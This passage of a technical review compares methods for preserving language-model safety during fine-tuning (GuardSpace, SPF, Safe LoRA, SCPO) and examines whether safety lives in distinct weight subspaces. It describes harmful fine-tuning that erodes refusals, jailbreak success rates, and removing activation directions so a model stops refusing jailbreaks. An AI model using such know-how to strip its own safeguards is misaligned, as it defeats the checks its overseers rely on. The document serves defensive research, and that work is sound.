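If a third token has the activation (1, 1, 0.01), the three activations span all three dimensions, so C has no zero eigenvalue. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00003. Under the exact definition, P is zero, which disconnects the adapter, so fine-tuning has no effect.

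The same can happen in a real model. The null space has as many dimensions as the layer has inputs, minus the rank of X, and the rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Most layers of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 inputs, so a hundred prompts of ten tokens each would leave at least 3,096 dimensions free. But GuardSpace uses 520 prompts to build P, which at ten tokens each would give X 5,200 columns. Since that is more than 4,096, there is no guarantee of any zero eigenvalues.

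Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 13% to 28%, so P can't have been zero everywhere. Perhaps the activations occupy fewer dimensions than the count allows, or perhaps the software treats very small eigenvalues as zero. The overview diagram in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* labels them "≈ 0", although the proof requires exact zeros.

The protection is only approximate when the method treats eigenvalues below a chosen cut-off as zero. The squared size of what leaks through on the recorded prompts, ‖PX‖_F², equals the sum of those eigenvalues. The trained adapter then acts on this leak, so the effect on refusals also depends on how large the adapter's weights have grown. A low cut-off leaves the adapter little room to learn, but raising it lets more through.

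The experiments show no sign that adding prompts uses up the null space. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 to 520. Accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% throughout. It should have fallen if an exact null space had been shrinking as prompts were added.

GuardSpace's two parts also have conflicting requirements for C. The starting values require C⁻¹, which exists only when C has no zero eigenvalues, while the projector requires zero eigenvalues. To solve this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues add small amounts to the diagonal of C until they can invert it. By default, they also use different sets of prompts for the two parts.

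Because the activations in X come from prompts, even an exact null space would protect only how the model processes the prompt and chooses the first token of its response. From the second token on, the model also processes its own output, and those activations aren't in X. This may matter little in practice, because a response that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal.

#### Results for GuardSpace

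In the main test, Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news, solving school maths problems from GSM8K, and summarising dialogues. SABT, a competing method, limits how much training can change the first few tokens of a response.

| Method | GSM8K harmful score | GSM8K accuracy | Average harmful score, four tasks | Average accuracy, four tasks |
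|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 34.6% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% | 43.1% | 62.7% |
| SafeInstr | 17.6% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 61.1% |
| BEA | 38.8% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 60.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% | 8.1% | 62.8% |
| SABT | 4.0% | 21.8% | 7.8% | 60.7% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% | 2.7% | 64.4% |

On GSM8K, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 26.0%. The safety gain is large, but the accuracy gain could be chance, since the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points even on all 1,319 test problems.

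The comparison also favours GuardSpace because its adapters have rank 128, while those of the other methods have rank 8. GuardSpace therefore trains 16 times as many parameters for the same layer. On the three tasks that both papers cover, seven rows of results for other methods match those in *AsFT* exactly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues seem to have copied them, so the agreement between the papers is less reassuring than two independent runs would be.

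Removing one part at a time shows that nearly all the safety comes from the null-space projector, while the special starting values mainly help with the task. Without the projector, the harmful score on GSM8K was 52.0%, almost as high as with plain LoRA. With the projector but ordinary starting values, the harmful score was 5.2% and accuracy was 26.2%. A random projector gave no protection.

GuardSpace does not lead on some other models. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, Safe LoRA had a harmful score of 12.0% and GuardSpace 12.4%. With Gemma-2-9B, SafeInstr and GuardSpace both scored 2.8%, but SafeInstr solved 76.2% of the problems and GuardSpace 70.2%. GuardSpace had the lowest average harmful score across four models, at 7.6%, followed by Safe LoRA at 11.7% and AsFT at 13.2%. On Llama-2, AsFT had a lower harmful score than Safe LoRA.

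Which method looks safer also depends on the measure. On a set of harmful prompts called HEx-PHI, GuardSpace had a higher harmful score than AsFT (18.8% versus 12.7%) but a lower attack success rate (3.3% versus 13.6%). The untouched model had a harmful score of 15.2% and an attack success rate of 1.5%, so the two measures count different responses as harmful.

A projector built from one set of prompts is useful only if it also protects against other prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built one from 520 toxic prompts about gender, race and religion, and tested it on 340 about disability. After fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.6%, the same as before, compared with 34.4% for LoRA and 3.8% for AsFT. This is encouraging, but all the prompts came from the same collection and differed mainly in which group they attacked. A harmful request written as computer code, like the one that got past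 the first Safe RLHF model, would be a harder test.

### SPF: removing conflicts from each step

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, look for safety in gradients. A gradient gives the change in the weights that would increase a loss fastest, and training steps in the opposite direction. Their method, SPF, has four stages at every step:

1. Compute the task gradient g_u from a batch of the user's data.
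2. Compute the safety gradient g_s from one harmful prompt paired with a refusal.
3. If the inner product of g_s and g_u is zero or positive, use g_u unchanged.
4. If it is negative, arrange both gradients as matrices, G_s and G_u, find the k strongest directions of G_s, and use G_u − U_kU_kᵀG_u instead. The columns of U_k are the k directions.

Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0). A task gradient of (2, 3) has a positive inner product with it, so SPF leaves the task gradient unchanged, and the step both improves task performance and makes the refusal more likely. A task gradient of (−2, 3) has an inner product of −2 with the safety gradient, so following it would make the refusal less likely. SPF changes it to (0, 3).

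The test in the third stage distinguishes SPF from Safe LoRA and AsFT, which treat a movement and its reverse alike. The test also allows SPF to make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 1.8% after fine-tuning on maths problems with SPF, compared with 23.6% for the original model and 29.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

SPF relies on the safety gradient having few important directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient. The directions from a single safety example also overlapped heavily with those from a large batch. The single example in the main experiments is a request for ways to bypass safety checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. Short, similar refusals would probably give a gradient with few important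 directions whatever their subject, so these figures don't establish that the directions are specific to safety.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove a bound on how much one step can raise the safety loss, which is the model's loss on the chosen refusal. For a learning rate η and a safety loss of smoothness L_s,

increase ≤ ½L_s η² ‖Pg_u‖²

where Pg_u is the task gradient after projection. Because η is small, η² is tiny. The proof assumes that the projection removes every component along the safety gradient. With ten directions in Llama, 15% of the squared size remains, which is up to 39% of the length, and it can contribute a much larger term proportional to η.

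The proof also covers only plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. This rescaling can give a step a new component along the directions that SPF has just removed. For example, the step (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but shrinking its first entry to 0.1 gives (0.1, −1), which is no longer perpendicular.

In the main comparison, Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The competing methods included SafeInstr, BEA and SABT, which they call by other names; Lisa, which alternates between safety data and task data; and EnchTable, which repairs the model after fine-tuning.

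| Method | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.4% | 84.9% | 0 |
| SafeInstr | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1,000 |
| BEA | 19.5% | 81.0% | 500 |
| Lisa | 12.6% | 83.2% | 500 |
| EnchTable | 5.4% | 84.0% | 1,000 |
| SABT | 1.5% | 83.6% | 256 |
| SPF | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1 |

SPF almost matched ordinary fine-tuning on maths and had the lowest attack success rate, but took about 28% more computing time. The comparison doesn't include Safe LoRA, AsFT, SaLoRA or GuardSpace. SABT appears in both this table and the GuardSpace one, but the models, data and judges differ, so SABT's results can't be used to rank SPF against GuardSpace.

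When Llama was trained on entirely harmful data, SPF also kept the attack success rate close to zero through twenty passes, while SABT's rate rose from 4.6% after five passes to 26.4% after twenty. However, the number of directions k has to be small. Ten to twenty were enough to stop nearly all attacks, and using 100 or more noticeably reduced accuracy on maths.

When the data was purely harmful, SPF returned the models to roughly their original attack success rates. The rate after SPF was 1.9% for Llama but 24.0% for Mistral, which had started at 23.6%.

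### What each method needs

All five methods start from the weights of an aligned model. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Base weights | Harmful prompts | Safe responses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Yes | None | None | After training |
| AsFT | Yes | None | None | During training |
| GuardSpace | No | 520 for each part | None | Before and during training |
| SPF | No | One | One | At every training step |

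The variant of AsFT for models without published base weights needs harmful training data instead. SaLoRA has to identify the model's safety features, which in practice requires inputs that activate them.

SPF only loosely fits the claim that nobody has to write a cost. Its safety loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give a particular refusal, is an explicit measure of safety, even if it comes from a single example. The person who writes that example decides what it protects. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues used an example about one category of harm, the protection didn't always extend to other categories. General examples worked across all the categories they tested.

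The protection also works only if whoever runs the training wants it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload. The company can insert a projection that a malicious customer can't remove. But someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without one.

Unlike a collision budget, a similarity threshold of 0.35 or a subspace of ten directions doesn't correspond to any level of harm. Researchers find good values by fine-tuning a model, sending it harmful prompts and counting the unsafe answers. Hsu and colleagues counted them using a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the moderation model Beaver-Dam-7B. These methods remove the cost function from training, but their developers still need one to check whether the training was safe.

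## Starting from a certified backup controller

A robotics engineer may have neither a reliable cost function nor an aligned model to copy, but often has a simple controller that brings the machine safely to rest. Safety systems usually keep this controller as a backup and switch to it when the main policy becomes unsafe. SCPO, a method from Cao and colleagues, instead starts training from the backup controller.

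Any learner that must find its limits by testing needs a safe starting point. *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (2023) notes that without one, it is impossible to ensure that every test respects the unknown constraints.

### A network that starts at zero

The combined policy is

π_θ(x) = π_safe(x) + φ_θ(x)

where x is the state, π_safe is the frozen backup and φ_θ is a neural network with weights θ, the only part that training changes. The network's last layer starts with all its weights at zero, so at first the policy issues exactly the backup's commands. Cao and colleagues took this idea from LoRA, whose update also starts at zero. In a small region around the resting point, the network stays switched off and the backup acts alone.

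Engineers can certify a simple controller far more easily than a deep network, so it makes sense to leave the certified backup untouched rather than train a single network to imitate it and then improve that network.

### Correcting an update without a gradient

Each safety requirement has a metric g(θ), which is zero or negative when the policy meets the requirement. SCPO can measure g by running the policy and doesn't need a formula for g or its gradient. For example, a simulator can measure how close a robot arm came to a wall without calculating how each of the policy's weights affected that distance.

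A few measurements can't limit what an arbitrary function does between them. SCPO therefore assumes that each metric bends slowly. For some constant L and any small weight change Δ,

|g(θ + Δ) − g(θ) − ∇g(θ)ᵀΔ| ≤ ½L‖Δ‖²

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient step Δ_raw, which ignores safety.
2. Measure the safety metrics of the policy that this step would produce.
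3. Add the step and its metrics to a bank of recent updates Δ₁, …, Δ_m.
4. Find the combination of banked updates that is closest to Δ_raw and that the smoothness bound shows to be safe.
5. Shorten this combination if necessary so that it reduces the task loss, then apply it.

The fourth step is a projection. It chooses coefficients c₁, …, c_m for the combined update Δ = Σ c_iΔ_i so as to

minimise ‖Δ − Δ_raw‖²

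subject to (1 − Σc_i) g(θ) + Σ c_i g(θ + Δ_i) + ½L(‖Δ‖² + Σ|c_i|‖Δ_i‖²) ≤ 0 for every metric

The terms without L extrapolate linearly from the measurements to predict the new metric. The terms with L allow for curvature, both along the new step and along the banked steps that supplied the slopes. The problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find the best solution. The problem's size depends on the number of banked updates and metrics, not on the number of weights.

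Suppose the bank contains only the proposed step, which has length 1. The metric is −0.5 now and would be 0.5 after the full step, and L is 0.2. If SCPO takes a fraction ξ of the step, the constraint is

−0.5(1 − ξ) + 0.5ξ + 0.1(ξ² + ξ) ≤ 0

or 0.1ξ² + 1.1ξ − 0.5 ≤ 0. This allows about 44% of the step. A straight line between the two measurements would reach zero at 50%, and the remaining six points are the allowance for curvature.

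### Why every adopted policy stays safe

The proof is by induction. The first policy is the backup, which meets the constraints. Whenever the current policy meets them, the projection has at least one solution, because setting every coefficient to zero leaves the policy unchanged. Any other solution also leads to a safe policy, so the same argument applies to the next update. Shortening a safe update keeps it safe, so the fifth step preserves the guarantee. Cao and colleagues also prove that any nonzero projected update points in a direction that reduces the task loss.

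The guarantee covers the policies that training adopts, but not the ones it tests. In the example, SCPO got the value of 0.5 for the full step by evaluating an unsafe policy. This is harmless in a simulator, but could cause an accident on a physical robot.

*Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method designed to avoid unsafe tests. It also starts from a known safe point, bounds each constraint with a quadratic and solves a series of convex problems. It estimates slopes from nearby test points, whose distance from the current point depends on how fast the constraints can change. However, it tests each parameter separately, so a network with 100,000 weights would need about 100,000 tests per update. SCPO needs one new test per update, but it tests the full proposed step.

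The quadratic bound matters most near a limit. In an example from Guo and colleagues, it allows a range of values about 27 times as wide as the range allowed by a bound that uses only the steepest possible slope.

SCPO can still be overcautious. In the worked case, it would accept the full step only if the metric afterwards were −0.2 or lower, although a measured value of −0.1 would already mean the step was safe. Cao and colleagues call this conservativeness the main limitation, because the projection can only recombine past updates. A policy at its safety limit can get stuck if no combination leads away from the limit.

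An underestimate of L is more dangerous. SCPO starts with an optimistic estimate, the steepest slope between banked measurements. It raises this estimate exponentially when a measurement contradicts the smoothness assumption. If L were 2 in the worked case, the 44% step could leave the metric as high as 0.18, which is unsafe. With the correct constant, the projection would have allowed only a 22% step. The proof assumes that L is large enough from the start, so it doesn't cover updates made before a measurement exposes the error.

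### The backup's certificate

For a moving system, g must guarantee that the policy will stay safe indefinitely, which no finite run can establish. Cao and colleagues get this guarantee from the backup controller's *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl.

The analysis covers linear systems with known, deterministic dynamics. Each step has a running cost, which is zero at rest and infinite if the state or the command breaks a limit. V(x) is the total future cost if the backup takes over in state x. V is finite wherever the backup can reach the resting region within the limits, and it falls as the backup incurs the remaining cost.

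The learned policy has to keep V falling too. Let Q(x, u) be the cost of taking action u now and then handing over to the backup, which is the running cost plus V at the next state. The condition is

Q(x, π_θ(x)) ≤ V(x) + τ(x)

where the tolerance τ(x) is smaller than the lowest possible running cost in state x. Subtracting the running cost from both sides shows that V is lower at the next state.

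Suppose V is 10, the running cost is at least 3 and the tolerance is 2, so the limit on Q is 12. An action with a cost of 4 that leads to a state where V is 7 has a Q of 11 and passes the test. If V in the next state is 9 instead, Q is 13 and the action fails, even though V would have fallen. The condition is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

A policy that meets this condition everywhere in the region where V is finite never leaves that region. Control engineers call such a region *forward invariant*. The overview *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes invariance as the central notion behind safety constraints. SCPO's metric g is the largest amount by which the policy breaks the condition anywhere in the region. Nobody can yet compute this maximum for a deep network, so the experiment below checks a grid of states instead.

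### Two small experiments

In the first experiment, which has no moving system, a network learns the curve sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(7x). The curve reaches about 1.95, but the network's output must stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for x from −3 to 3. The backup always outputs zero. SCPO checks the limit at 64 evenly spaced points and trains on 64 fresh examples per epoch. The network followed the curve where it was safe and levelled off at the limit elsewhere, without violations.

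For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained a network with a fixed penalty of weight 1, the only weight they tried, and it didn't stay strictly within the limit. Clipping the output at 1.4 would have satisfied the constraint at every x, so the task shows how the projection works but not that it is needed.

The second experiment uses a *double integrator*, in which a limited force must bring a body moving along a line to rest. Its position and velocity must each stay between −15 and 15, and the force between −1 and 1. The backup is a standard linear controller. The network learns to imitate a "malicious expert", an aggressive controller with added noise, which fails to stabilise the body from some states where the backup succeeds. SCPO checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid of 50 by 50 states.

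The trained policy still stabilised the body wherever the backup did. From one example starting state, its path came closer to the expert's while staying within the limits. That is what SCPO should do with harmful demonstrations. However, the system has only two state variables, and the evidence is limited to plots, with no success rates over repeated training runs.

The grid points are also about 0.6 apart, and SCPO checks nothing between them. The theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the lowest possible running cost. In this experiment, the tolerance is the squared length of the state. If the running cost is the one the backup's design implies (the squared length of the state plus the squared force), the two are equal, and V could stay constant when the force is zero.

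Neither experiment trains on a reward, since one fits a curve and the other imitates a controller. The experiments also don't compare SCPO with CPO or a Lagrangian method. Cao and colleagues argue that those methods need gradients of the constraints, which SCPO's setting doesn't provide. But reinforcement learning can estimate the gradient of an expected cost from recorded costs, so the comparison was possible for requirements that can be written as expected costs.

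### Are there really no costs and no reference?

SCPO avoids explicit constraint costs only in the narrow sense that it has no separate cost whose expected sum must stay within a budget. Someone still has to write the running cost that V adds up and choose the limits at which it becomes infinite. The limit of 1.4 in the first experiment is also a human choice. Like a cost function, the certificate does not cover hazards that the designer forgot.

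The backup also serves many of the same functions as the aligned model in Safe LoRA and SaLoRA. It supplies trusted behaviour at the start, stays frozen, and provides the standard for later updates. In the control experiment, SCPO measures safety by the backup's future cost. SCPO therefore needs a reference policy, though not an aligned language model.

SCPO does differ in taking the worst result over the states or runs it checks, so good results can't offset a bad one as they can when the limit is on an average. It also measures how an update changes behaviour, so it doesn't have to assume that safety is encoded in particular directions in weight space.

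A certified backup controller has a safety proof derived from the equations of motion, whereas alignment training only makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests. The aligned model in the Safe LoRA tests answered some harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

SCPO's safety proof assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic. If wind can push the robot, two runs from the same state can differ, so one safe run doesn't show that the next will be safe. The proof also assumes that the equations describe the real robot. And because the backup controller is certified only for a stated region, the proof doesn't cover a robot that starts outside it.

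### Backups on larger systems

The 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 states. At the same resolution, a system with ten state variables would need about 10¹⁷. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that methods for computing the whole safe region have the same problem, because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) certify only a small region around a resting state, where a linear controller and a simple Lyapunov function are enough. They then train a recovery policy to reach that region quickly. This policy needs no certificate, because the system simulates it from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the certified region, the current state counts as recoverable. A filter then changes the main policy's commands as little as possible to keep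 recovery possible.

They tested this on a wheeled vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. Both tasks deliberately reward following a path that leaves the safe area. The quadrotor's path is a loop that rises to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. The percentages below come from 1,000 simulated episodes for each of ten training runs, and the errors are average distances from the requested path.

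| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Filter, hand-designed recovery | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter, learned recovery | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Replacing the hand-designed recovery policy with a learned one mainly improved performance. The learned policy could rescue the quadrotor from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the filter interfered less. With a high fixed penalty and no filter, the quadrotor was almost as safe, but there was no proof of safety and it followed the path less accurately than with the learned recovery policy.

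When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell to 0%. This supports Cao and colleagues' objection that the policy under a filter may be safe only while the filter is running. SCPO aims to make the weights themselves safe, but nobody has shown that it can do so for a system as complex as the quadrotor.

Both approaches can reject safe behaviour because they judge safety by what the backup can do. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that such filters often judge an action by whether the backup could recover from it, not by whether the main policy would remain safe if left alone. SCPO's Q similarly assumes that the backup takes over after one action. For example, a skilled driver might safely take a bend at a speed from which a cautious backup couldn't recover, and either approach would then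 slow the car. Gatekeeper, one of the filters they review, reduces this problem by searching for the latest safe moment to switch to the backup.

### A backup for a language model

The obvious backup for a chatbot is a program that answers every message with "I can't help with that." It is easy to certify against harmful text, and it can always refuse again. But a refusal isn't always safe when a model controls something. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

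One system used reinforcement learning to train a monitor and a fallback policy that read text descriptions of the situation. In simulated driving, it reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. Even a version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2%. The monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback couldn't recover, so it often overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. A certificate is supposed to rule out such errors. Training also required a simulator and a written measure of the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

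SCPO's other requirements are just as hard to meet for language. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, so no test set could cover them as a grid covers a small range of positions and velocities. If g counts harmful answers, no curvature constant can satisfy the smoothness bound, because a tiny weight change can flip one token and raise the count from 0 to 1. The probability of a harmful answer does change smoothly with the weights, but it has to be estimated from samples.

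*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) provides a narrower guarantee for language models. It bounds the probability that a model with a limited job, such as customer support, produces text outside its subject, even when a user tries to make it do so. The bound concerns the subject of an answer, so it doesn't rule out harmful advice within the permitted subject.

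*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SCPO's starting point. It starts with a policy already known to keep some measured loss within a tolerance, and limits how much more likely an improved policy can make any response. If the safe policy gives an answer 1% of the time and the improved one 20%, the ratio is 20, and a limit of 5 would hold the answer to about 5%. Data from the safe policy determines the limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected loss stays within the tolerance even with finite data. The user still has to define the loss and supply the safe policy, and the guarantee covers only the average loss.

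## Can safety be separated from everything else a model learned?

A certified backup controller stays separate from whatever a robot learns later, because training doesn't change it. An aligned language model, by contrast, uses the same weight matrices to refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to add up a restaurant bill. Subspace methods therefore rely on the empirical claim that some directions in those matrices matter for safety and for little else. If that claim is false, a projection that protects refusals will also keep the model from learning some of the new skill.

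*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety occupies a distinct linear subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that it does not. The results are strong evidence against the subspace Safe LoRA uses being distinct to safety, but weaker evidence against the smaller subspaces other researchers have found.

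### Keeping only the alignment directions

As in Safe LoRA, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference. They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs, and kept only the part of each update that lay within the leading alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, this projection should affect the two updates differently.

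They also ran two controls with the same number of directions. In one, they drew the directions at random from the same decomposition, and in the other, they took them from a random matrix.

The share of an update's squared length that remained grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. For a given number of directions, this share was the same whether they were alignment directions or controls, and whether the update came from maths training or harmful training. Harmful updates were therefore no more or less concentrated in the alignment directions than in the controls.

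The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions, alongside the random-matrix control. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy before and after full update | Leading half | Random half | Harmfulness before and after full update | Leading half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
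| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In every model, the leading half preserved more of both the maths skill and the harm than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify whatever the model is learning.

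They describe the two effects as equal, but their figures suggest that the effect on harmfulness was larger. On average across the five models, the leading half kept 47% of the gain in accuracy and 54% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random half kept 35% and 30%. The leading half's advantage was about twice as large for harmfulness, although the accuracy differences are only one to three points and the tables give no error bars.

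Either way, the result is evidence against Safe LoRA's assumption that the part of an update inside the alignment subspace is safe. Here, that part was more harmful than a random part of the same size.

### Removing them from a mixed update

A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data is more likely to face a mixture of good and bad examples. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained the models on data that was 20% harmful and 80% maths, then removed the leading alignment directions from the update. They report that both harmfulness and accuracy fell, whereas a working safety filter would reduce only harmfulness. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

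The tables for this experiment are hard to match to that description. Their captions refer to keeping the directions, and the values rise with the fraction, as they would if it were the fraction kept. If so, keeping half of the directions gave Llama-2 an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness score of 2.15, whether the half was leading or random, while the whole update gave 30% and 3.08. For this model, the leading directions no longer caused extra harm once the harmful examples were mixed with maths.

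Several checks support the general finding. In two Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed after projection, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so the projections hadn't broken the models or made them refuse everything. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from maths either.

A company's alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the resulting weight difference probably doesn't reflect safety alone. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned base models only on answers labelled safe. The leading directions of the weight difference again amplified both maths and harm. But this training hardly made the models safe. The Llama-2 version had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned model, so the experiment provides little evidence about updates that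 do teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Measuring how far two subspaces overlap

The leading alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with a measure called *mode subspace overlap*. For each update, they took the fewest directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions, then

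overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. With 100 directions each in 4,096 dimensions, chance gives about 0.024. If the two sets share ten directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 0.10.

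Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, the updates from both should lie in it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, while the maths and safety updates did in the models trained only on safe answers.

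This is good evidence that updates share many general learning directions, but weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists, because the measure counts every direction equally. Suppose each update uses 100 directions. The maths and harmful updates share 20 general ones, while the harmful and alignment updates share 10 general ones and one that controls refusals. The overlaps would be 0.20 and 0.11, and a reader could not tell from them that the second pair shares a refusal direction.

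The last experiment applied the same measure to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and recorded each layer's activations at the last generated token. The activations from the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from the maths prompts.

A model's activations can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the two sets span overlapping subspaces. If harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 1) and (3, 2), and harmless ones produce (5, −1) and (3, −2), both sets span the same plane and their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. The paper's conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable" is therefore stronger than this experiment supports.

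### Evidence for a few safety directions

SPF, the method that removes conflicts from each training step, is based on measurements of gradients. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions in Mistral and Qwen, as it is in Llama. The ten strongest directions held 88% of the safety gradient's squared size in Mistral and 90% in Qwen, compared with between 32% and 48% for the maths and code gradients.

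They also compared the directions from one refusal with those from a full batch, using the same overlap formula as Ponkshe and colleagues, and got an overlap of more than 0.8. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many directions they compared. In 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.002 for ten directions but 0.49 for 2,000.

More direct evidence comes from changing a model's activations and observing how its behavior changes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks. For each layer, they then fitted the matrix W that best mapped the activations before training to those after it, and decomposed W − I to find the directions that had changed most.

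The change had few important directions. After supervised training, one direction was enough to explain the chosen share of the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the leading direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions, perpendicular to it, responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT.

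When Pan and colleagues removed one of these smaller directions during generation, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others. Removing the leading direction in layer 25 eliminated the refusals learned in this training. Pan and colleagues report that the model kept its general abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a selective effect on safety and didn't find it. But the directions describe only what one round of training added, and Pan and colleagues expect more varied safety data to produce more directions.

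*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites pruning experiments in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. Ponkshe and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, freezing the weights important to safety wasn't enough to keep a model safe during fine-tuning.

### Few directions can still be shared ones

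Much of the disagreement comes from confusing "low-rank" with "exclusive to safety". Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction from a maths gradient of (0, 1, 1) leaves it unchanged, but removing it from a maths gradient of (1, 1, 1) takes away a third of its squared length. The safety gradient has rank one in both cases, so you can't tell from its singular values which case applies.

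SPF's own measurements show that safety shares directions with maths and code. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that the safety gradient usually pointed partly against the maths and code gradients. If the safety gradient used entirely separate directions from the other two, its inner product with each would be zero and they couldn't conflict.

A defence can still work if maths training also uses the safety directions. If a maths training update is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, removing ten of them reduces its squared length by 1%. SPF requires that there be few safety directions and that maths training use many others. This is consistent with SPF's results, in which removing ten directions hardly affected maths accuracy but removing 100 or more did.

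Ponkshe and colleagues mostly tested subspaces much larger than ten directions. The smallest fraction in their tables is 1%, or 40 directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows, and the next is 25%. Keeping 1% of Llama-2's directions changed its harmfulness by less than 0.1, so the experiments provide little evidence about a defence that removes ten.

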